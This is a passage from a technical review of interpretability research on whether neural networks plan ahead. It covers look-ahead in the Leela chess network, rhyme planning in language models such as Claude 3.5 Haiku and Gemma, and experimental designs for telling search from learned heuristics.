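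*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared small networks of different depths, with the number of weights held fixed. Networks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5% and 81.3% of the puzzles, and a network of 32 layers did no better than one of 8. This uneven trend is only a hint about how the networks solve puzzles, because extra layers would help with both internal search and recognizing complicated patterns.

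The player sometimes failed to win from winning positions. Stockfish reports the number of moves to a forced mate, but Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced mate into a 100% chance of winning, so the network was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves and could drift from one winning plan to another. An endgame table avoids this problem because the listed distance to the win falls with every correct move, and a player who follows it is sure to get there. The researchers addressed the weakness by consulting Stockfish when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, so in those positions the player did depend on a search engine.

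### Later moves inside Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to match the share of the search's visits that each move received,

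target(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a. The policy network is therefore an amortized version of a search by design. Training specifies only what the network should output, however, so it could still look ahead internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that the chess network Leela looks ahead. The version they studied is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They used it without the surrounding search, so it chose each move in one forward pass. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next turn.

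In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looked ahead would need some representation of the rook's move before it chose the knight's. The researchers expected to find it at h4, the third move's target square (where the piece lands), because the network's final layers compute each move's score from the squares involved.

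They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could also solve, since look-ahead is less likely to matter there. They also discarded puzzles that Leela failed. About 22,500 remained. For each, they made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

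log [ p / (1 − p) ]

where p is the probability that Leela gives it.

In the early layers, the square where the position had changed mattered most. The third move's target square stood out in the middle layers, and the first move's target square in the late layers. Replacing the activations at the third move's target in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's target, the largest effect at any other square averaged 0.55.

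One attention head in layer 12, which Jenner and colleagues call L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

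The third experiment used a probe modeled on this head. If h_y is the activation vector at square y, and t₁ is the first move's target, the probe gives each square the score

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁

where U and V are learned matrices, and predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights managed 15%, so most of the information came from Leela's training.

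### Two explanations for the backward flow

Leela's network seems to reason backward because information about the third move reaches the first move's square just before the network chooses a move. A planner that worked backward from checkmate would behave this way, starting with the rook's mate on h4, finding that White must prepare it first, and arriving at the knight move.

A forward search would also send information from h4 to g6. It would try the knight move, then the pawn's capture, then the rook move, find that this is mate, and raise its estimate of the knight move. The last step is a value backup, which runs backward even though the search runs forward. Jenner described much the same two possibilities to Filan in *38.3*, a podcast episode about the work, and said that the experiments do not distinguish between them.

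Leela also has heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, which should hide what the rook could do once it arrived. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. Considering the consequences of a move is closer to forward search (progression), although a planner working backward from mate would also need to know that the rook gives mate on h4.

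The evidence also comes from unusual positions, since only 2.5% of the original puzzles passed the filters. In 83% of those, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, usually because Leela had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Look-ahead may therefore contribute little to Leela's play in ordinary positions, where learned heuristics are often enough.

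### One line of play or several

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search in a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves along one line of play and uses them. Search would also require comparing different lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it examined one promising line, found that it fails, and fell back on a safe move without examining other lines. The published experiments used puzzles with a single best line, so they could not test whether the network compares lines.

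In Filan's interview, Jenner described an informal test on a few positions with two winning first moves. When the researchers disrupted one of these moves, Leela's evaluation stayed high. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A network that takes the better of two options would show this pattern, but the team did not turn the test into a full experiment.

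In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) collected 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly divided between two good lines, A and B, with different first and third moves. Disrupting the target square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. Leela's choice therefore depends on both continuations, which would not happen if it followed only one line. The result does not show that Leela found either line by working back from mate.

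Cruz also reported that the network looks up to seven moves ahead. The count includes both players' turns and the move Leela is about to make, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Probes found the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, but more accurately than probes on a random network did.

Leela's mechanisms also varied with the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of the three moves landed on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square Leela had first moved to and Leela then moved elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was more important in positions that led to checkmate, while a neighboring head, L12H17, was more important in the others.

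A general search procedure would not need separate parts for such cases. But L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred on moves one to three or later, so it is more general than a rule for one kind of opening sacrifice. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### Patterns that span several moves

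A commenter on Jenner's forum post argued that pattern recognition could explain all the evidence for look-ahead. Suppose a network has learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and cannot escape to g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. At first it will sometimes recommend the move when it doesn't work, but with more training it learns the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

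This network would also need information about h4, so changing the activations there would make its choice of move worse, and a probe could learn to predict the rook's move. But the network would not have tried any moves. It would have stored a long description of the positions in which one combination works, and it would miss any exception that was absent from its training data. A network that looked ahead could combine what it knew about knights, guards and mates to handle an exception it had never seen.

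Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between a learned heuristic and an algorithm. A network might learn a mating pattern only for particular squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for rook mates on any file, or for a still wider class. Each step makes the mechanism more general, until it amounts to an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and took the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms across many positions.

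A critic proposed testing whether a chess network looks ahead by training it to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, with one type of combination removed from the mate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead should still recognize mates of that type, because it can follow its own recommended moves until mate. Jenner thought that a network might pass this test without looking ahead if the two predictions shared most of their computation.

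The critic later ran a simpler experiment on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move remained, and Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, but longer mates should have been harder if it had found these moves by looking ahead to the mate. Looking ahead should also have made its estimated chance of winning high, but the estimate was about 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it missed. For solved problems in which White was far behind in material, the estimate was almost zero.

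These results are good evidence that Leela often picks a winning first move without seeing the win, but weaker evidence about how it plays in general. The research team replied that the problems may be too hard, so that Leela gets many first moves right because they look natural. The team noted that its own filtering was meant to exclude such cases. Mate length is also a poor measure of difficulty here, since composers may give short problems more surprising first moves. The critic accepted that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit the data, and the team agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

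### Correct moves that the network abandons

Even where Leela does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from every layer of the same network by removing the contributions of all later layers and applying the usual output step. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

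The signs of look-ahead were still there. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Most forgotten solutions are sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the late layers toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they altered the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

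The intervention's results support their explanation, but other explanations could also account for them. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore solutions the network had already found. Bold moves tend to work in puzzles, so any change that makes the network play more boldly will probably help.

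To check whether Leela's network was trained to choose the safe moves, the researchers ran its training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network therefore falls short of the search it was trained to imitate, most likely because such positions are rare in its training games.

A researcher who had examined only the middle layers would have found future moves, shown that they affect the output, and still predicted the wrong move. The Sokoban experiments avoided this problem by checking that the agent followed the edited plan.

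### Changed conditions and extra computation

One way to distinguish a stored answer from a search is to test transfer to new conditions, such as moving the last edge of the nine-node graph from C to F. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a similar test on chess in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on the same color. They then tested it on unfamiliar positions.

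| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Starting positions with shuffled back rows | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's ability to follow the rules for how pieces move transferred much further than its ability to choose good moves. Agreement with Stockfish also drops when many moves are equally good, which partly explains the low figure for shuffled starting positions. But in the most extreme positions, the network rarely chose any of Stockfish's ten best moves. Mészáros and colleagues also found that it played full games from shuffled starting positions worse than engines that search. A Stockfish-style engine applies the same search procedure to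 any legal position, although its evaluations may be less reliable in unusual ones.

A second test is to allow more computation, which improves a search but doesn't change the result of a table lookup. Leela's policy network always runs through its 15 layers once, so it can't be given more time within a forward pass. Adding simulations around the network raises its tournament rating, but that gain comes from the external search. Even a very small search would help with the forgotten puzzles, because in 97.0% of them the network's separate estimate of the chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move the network selected.

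### Mixtures of search and stored values

Both tests become harder to interpret when a system combines search with stored values. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe one such combination, called plan-until-habit. The planner searches forward to a limited depth and then relies on values learned from experience for everything beyond it. For shortest paths, the estimated distance from a node v with a search depth of k is

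D_k(v) = min over paths of k steps [ k + h(u) ]

where u is the node at the end of the path and h(u) is its stored distance. If a path reaches the goal sooner, the planner uses its actual length.

Suppose this planner still has the old table for the nine-node graph after the last edge has moved. With a depth of three, it searches forward from S to C and F. The table gives 1 for C and infinity for F, so the planner wrongly goes to A. With a depth of four, it finds that F leads to G and C leads nowhere, so it goes to D. The depth-three planner fails the transfer test even though it searches. A network trained on both versions of the graph could pass without searching, by checking which edge is present and recalling the matching answer.

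Extra computation can mislead readers in the same way. Increasing the search depth from one to three does not improve this planner's performance, even though it searches further. A gain from extra time, such as the Sokoban agent's gain from thinking steps, also need not come from search.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study people. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, and a second choice there may earn money. After a reward, a person who relies on habit tends to repeat the first choice, while a person who plans may switch if that choice led to the less usual situation. The original study found a mixture of habit and planning. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, later work showed that sophisticated habits can look like planning, and that planning with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like habit.

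Many trained networks probably combine search with learned heuristics. The tree-climbing transformer combines a climb from the goal with a learned rule against stepping onto leaves. Leela's network combines some look-ahead with a preference for safe moves, in proportions that seem to differ from one position to the next. Showing that a network looked ahead in one set of puzzles therefore gives little evidence of how it chose its move in another.

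## Language models that prepare a later word

Leela's network uses information about a later move when it chooses the first one, and language models can do something similar with words. Rhymed couplets are the usual test. The first line limits how the second can end, and the rest of the second line has to lead sensibly to that ending.

A model might improvise, writing most of the second line without representing its ending and finding a rhyme only at the last word. Or it might choose one or more possible endings in advance and write the line to lead to one of them.

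### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to improvise. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they built an approximate copy of the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that replaces part of each layer with features people can often interpret. In this copy they could trace which features raised the probability of "rabbit" and which earlier features activated those.

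The trace led back to the line break, before the first word of the second line. There, features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the same time. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers tested this explanation on the model itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time, even where it spoiled the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

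The words before the ending changed too. The "rabbit" features had also activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model led up to the other candidate, "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing the later word's representation therefore changed both that word and something before it. Evidence that a model conditions on a later output must include both changes.

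It is unclear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some of the features or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they picked their examples from those successes. The 70% figure covers only the last word of the line, and the evidence about earlier words comes from a handful of examples.

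### Two definitions and a simpler method

Studies of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have since tried to make the idea measurable. Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation at an earlier position that encodes some property of a later goal word. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words before the goal. These terms are unrelated to progression and regression in classical planning.

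Hanna and Ameisen turn the two stages into causal conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have a representation that

1. causes it to write a particular word or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, and
2. causes it to write a context that makes this word fit.

The early representation of "Austin" in their Texas example probably meets only the first condition, since the model doesn't need it to write "is".

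The two groups differ on what counts as a goal. For Maar and colleagues, a goal can be a whole rhyme family, such as all words that end in "-ight", so a model may count as planning without having chosen a specific word.

Their method needs no transcoder. They average a model's activations at one position over many first lines with the old rhyme, do the same for the new rhyme, and compute a steering vector

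v = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They then add v at that one position and let the model write the second line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines first differ four words before the rhyme.

### One word ahead

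Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the smallest case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested it on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All five models did well on "a", but that is also the safer guess, and the two smallest models always chose it. Accuracy on "an" rose steadily through the middle sizes and passed 80% only in the largest model.

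If there were five dogs and four went away, one remains, so the next sentence should begin "Now there is". The smaller models often did the subtraction correctly but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers tested whether the planned noun causes the choice of article by changing the noun's features. When "an" was the right article, setting the features to zero made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases a model had got wrong, even in the models with four and eight billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The noun's features seem to matter mainly when they override a tendency to write "a".

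Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the noun's features raise the probability of "an" largely through other features that promote an article. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning, but Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

When Maar and colleagues steered answers from a noun such as "elephant" toward one such as "whale", "an" became rarer and "a" more common in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from one billion to 32 billion weights. This doesn't contradict the poor results of the small Qwen-3 models, because a model can have a connection between the noun and its article but use it too weakly to get the article right. Maar and colleagues tested whether steering toward a noun shifts the article, while Hanna and Ameisen also tested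 whether the model gets the article right without steering.

### Whole lines

A model writing a couplet has to prepare for a word several positions away, and the results for this task are harder to reconcile. To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word, hid the first line, and had the same model fill in the ending. If the remaining words lead toward a rhyme, the model should choose a word from that rhyme family more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes.

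All the models did so. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs, so steering had changed more than the last word. The researchers also compared the model's next-word probabilities with steering, q, and without it, p, at each position in the line, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ_w p(w) log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

which is zero when the two agree. They counted the positions where D exceeded 1. Larger models and models with further training to follow instructions generally scored higher on this and the other measures.

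Hanna and Ameisen saw much less backward planning in couplets. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of 985 first lines correctly, and steering it toward a different rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, so it did some forward planning. They then removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the model complete both sets while steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often in both, so the words it had written under steering did not help prepare the ending.

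Regeneration detects any tendency above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the last word, and strong steering at that point could hide a modest contribution from the words before. Most likely, these models plan backward over a whole line, but only weakly.

The larger Qwen-3 models do little planning at the start of the second line. Later, features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually late in the line.

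In a few couplets, Qwen-3 14B had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added features of this kind to models as they continued simple children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream", which is planning over a few words rather than a line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

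All the models that Maar and colleagues tested responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also responded strongly at the line break. If a researcher changes the activations at "fright" to resemble those at "fear", the network has in effect read a different word, and any model that rhymes will then rhyme with "fear", even if it hasn't planned anything. Information about the rhyme can be at the line break only if the network has moved it there, because a line break has no sound of its own.

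Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word, about eight tokens away on average, much better than similar probes predicted a token that far ahead in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, probes also predicted the rhyme word clearly better at the line break than at the next position.

The researchers then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word and copied activations from one run into the other at every layer. This table gives the share of lines that switched to the other prompt's rhyme.

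| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break. The other models encode the rhyme there but take it from the last word when they generate text.

In Gemma-3-27B, the last word controls the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break controls it after that. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Copying only what these heads bring from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for copying everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, so they are rough. They also measure only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it changed.

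The line break is not the only route even in this model. When Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to only one of the last word and the line break, the model could still rhyme and plan, but it failed when they blocked both.

The exceptions are Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B among the open models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3 70B is much larger than either Gemma model. It is also unclear whether the Gemma models store the same thing as Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words at the line break in Haiku. The evidence for the Gemma models comes from steering and copying by rhyme, which would work equally well if the network had stored only a sound.

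### Steering that reaches only the next word

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the line-break intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The most informative version stopped the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for a new rhyme word made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The end of the line did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still ends on the original rhyme.

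Jacopin may have used the wrong features, having searched for ones that directly promote a rhyme word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. A further test did not use features. It took two poems that were identical up to the rhyme word just before the line break, and copied the model's entire internal state at the line break from one to the other, at every layer. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines with the copying and in 4 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

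This last test covers only Gemma 2 2B, but its result fits what Ma and Rui found in most larger models, where the rhyme comes from the last word and copying at the line break has little effect. Jacopin treats the results as limiting the Haiku finding rather than refuting it. The results show that an intervention at the line break can be very strong without being an intervention on a plan, so researchers need to check which word it affects.

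None of these studies tests a current flagship model. Haiku is the only proprietary model they test, and Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Jacopin examined open models with at most 32 billion weights. Several of the results suggest that backward planning grows with model size, so it may be stronger in today's largest models, but the trend is too uneven to extrapolate with confidence.

### Choosing a word when the ending is known

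A model could meet all of these definitions by representing "rabbit" at the line break, choosing the words that follow to suit it, and ending the line with it. It still need not be using regression, because choosing a word to suit a known ending is a problem of conditional probability.

Let c be the text so far, g the planned ending and w a possible next word. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | g, c) = P(g | w, c) P(w | c) / P(g | c)

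The denominator is the same for every w, so only the two factors in the numerator affect the choice. One is how likely w is to come next, regardless of how the line ends. The other is how likely the line is to end in g if w comes next. The following example uses invented numbers for the text "His hunger was".

| Next word | P(w given c) | P("rabbit" given w, c) | Product | P("habit" given w, c) | Product |
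|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

With no planned ending, "a" is three times as likely as "like". When the planned ending is "rabbit", "like" is almost seven times as likely as "a". When it is "habit", "a" is 30 times as likely as "like". Lindsey and colleagues saw this pattern when they suppressed one candidate.

A program could compute the right-hand side by trying each possible next word and estimating how the line would end, a kind of forward search. But a network can also learn the left-hand side directly, because its training text contains many lines that end in "rabbit", and each is an example of what tends to come before that word. Once the network represents the ending early, it only has to learn which words go with it, much as it learns which words tend to follow "carrot". The result is an amortized mapping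 from the ending and context to the next word, with no intermediate subgoal.

Training doesn't have to reward planning for this to happen. The probability that a language model learns to predict is

P(w | c) = Σ_g P(g | c) P(w | g, c)

where the sum runs over all possible endings. A network can therefore improve its prediction of the next word by first estimating how the line will end. It would then have reason to keep several endings active, each with its own weight, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". Whether Haiku's network really divides the problem this way is a guess, but the formula shows that ordinary next-word training is enough to make the division useful.

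Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as reasoning backward from "rabbit" to a plausible transition. The comparison features sit between the planned word and "like", and one could call them a subgoal, such as "write a comparison". But a learned association could produce this link, as it could the one between "accountant" and "an", and the experiments do not show the network comparing several ways to lead up to "rabbit".

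### A chain of targets

Better evidence would be a chain in which the network derives each intermediate target from the one that comes later in the line. It might represent "rabbit", derive "like a starving" as the words before it, and derive an opening about hunger from those words. If so, replacing the middle target while keeping "rabbit" should change the opening. If the opening depends on "rabbit" but not on the middle target, the network is conditioning each word on the ending separately.

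Such a chain is hard to identify in verse because many different phrases can lead to the same word and nobody can list what each one requires. Arithmetic is stricter, so it could provide a clearer test. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a forum post about the research on Claude Haiku, one reader suggested a possible example by comparing the rhymes to a case in which Claude decides what number a calculation should end with and then finds steps that lead there. This comparison is the reader's interpretation.

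Suppose a calculation adds 3 to an unknown number and multiplies the result by 5, and the answer has to be 20. Working backward gives 4 before the multiplication and 1 before the addition. If a researcher changes the multiplier to 10 but keeps the answer at 20, these targets should become 2 and −1. If a network's activations changed in this way, and its written steps depended on them, the network would be deriving subgoals from a model of the operations.

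That would still be backward chaining without a choice, like the climb up the tree. A choice would arise if the last step squared a number and the answer had to be 16, because both 4 and −4 would work. The network would then have to keep whichever one it could reach from the numbers it was given.

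## Experiments that can tell the alternatives apart

Changing the multiplier in an arithmetic problem would be a good test of backward planning because few other mechanisms would produce the same change in the subgoals. Most published evidence is less specific, since different mechanisms can give the same answers and can even respond the same way when a researcher intervenes inside the network.

### Many explanations of one network

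Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. In the first search, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 readings each. In the second search, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from another input and checked whether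 the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they used their neurons more efficiently.

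Larger networks can also have alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative groups are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

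Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier research in which networks trained from different random seeds consistently learned the same algorithm but represented it differently. For a claim about backward planning, the algorithm matters more than the exact neurons.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A researcher who already has an algorithm in mind can fit it too freely. The usual method translates a network's activations h into variables with a reversible map φ, replaces one variable with its value from another run, and translates back:

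h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h), with the chosen variable taken from φ(h_other) )

If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard can't distinguish between algorithms when φ can be any reversible function. Under a few mild conditions, such as no layer losing information about the input, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task.

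They also trained such maps on language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models' task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. A complex enough map matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. A researcher using the same method might find the subgoal "at B" in a network that has never learned to follow a path.

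In practice, the maps for one of three algorithms never scored much above 50% in a smaller network, and the language-model maps failed on names absent from their training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply on this kind of failure. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, but argues that a good explanation should also predict how the network handles new inputs. A map for subgoals should therefore work on graphs with unfamiliar shapes and node names.

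Another reply is to allow only linear maps. For the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, so they tracked what the model had learned much better than the complex maps did. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose one direction in a network's activations separates graphs in which C leads to G from graphs in which F does, and an unrelated direction pushes the output from A toward D. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable that looks like the subgoal "at C" or "at F". Swapping this variable between runs would change the first move as regression predicts, even if the network never uses the first direction to choose a move.

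Researchers found a variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one when the model added two-digit numbers. Changing the variable changed the tens digit. Yet removing the two dimensions that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't quite prove that the model doesn't use the variable. Still, researchers who find a subgoal should check both that changing it controls the output and that the network needs it.

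None of this makes the question hopeless. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials an experiment needs. To establish a claim with an error rate of at most α takes on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where D* is the information that each trial gives for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If both predict the same result, D* is zero and no number of trials will do. In one example, two small systems had identical outputs for every input at the time of measurement, so testing those outputs could never separate them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

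### Five mechanisms on one graph

A useful test therefore needs a measurement whose result depends on which of the rival mechanisms the planner uses. The six tests use the nine-node graph, with S as the start and G as the goal, and compare simplified versions of serial backward chaining, path merging, value backup, an amortized heuristic and superposed subgoals. A round is one layer of a transformer or one pass through a recurrent network.

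Serial backward chaining holds one subgoal at a time. At C it must choose between B and H, so on this graph it counts as regression search. With superposed subgoals, one vector holds the candidates of a backward search. It contains C, then B and H together, then A. Path merging stores the nodes that each node can reach. Value backup uses the same reward of 1 and discount of 0.9 as before.

### Counting links per layer

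Backward chaining, value backup and superposed subgoals all reach one link further from G each round, so C, B, A and S become readable one round apart. Path merging reaches two links after one merge and four after the next, so A and S become readable together. We have no reason to expect either pattern from an amortized heuristic.

A route of four links is too short for a reliable count of rounds, but on a route of 16 links the linear mechanisms need 16 rounds and merging needs four. Researchers have made this kind of measurement on several transformers. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their tree network handled one link per layer, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found merging in another network. The two networks also differ in design. Every token in the merging network could attend to every other token, while tokens in the tree network could attend only to earlier ones.

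The count is less informative for a recurrent network, whose pace can vary, or for a convolutional network that moves information only one square per layer.

### Looking for a mark on H

A forward search would never mark H, because no path leads from S to H. After its first merge, path merging records that H leads to G. Value backup gives H the same value as B, 0.9, and superposed subgoals include both H and B. Serial chaining marks H only if it tries that branch. An amortized heuristic doesn't need to represent H, though it may do so for other reasons.

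A second probe can identify path merging by testing whether the network also records that D leads to F when the goal is G. Path merging stores this because it works on every node, whereas the mechanisms that start from G don't need it.

Both probes need a control, because a probe might work out these facts from the edge list by itself. To test whether the network can use a mark on H, a researcher could copy H's activations into a run on a graph where S leads to H, H leads nowhere and A is a dead end. If the copied activations encode that H leads to G, and the network uses this information, it should become more likely to move to H.

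The test on H is a proposal, but Zhu and colleagues made a related comparison in their continuous-thought network. Nodes unreachable from the start scored lowest, as a forward search predicts.

### Adding a second reward

In the earlier example, a reward of 0.95 for entering F was enough to make value backup switch from A to D. If the reward is x, the switch should happen as x passes 0.9, where the two routes are equally good (0.9²x = 0.9³).

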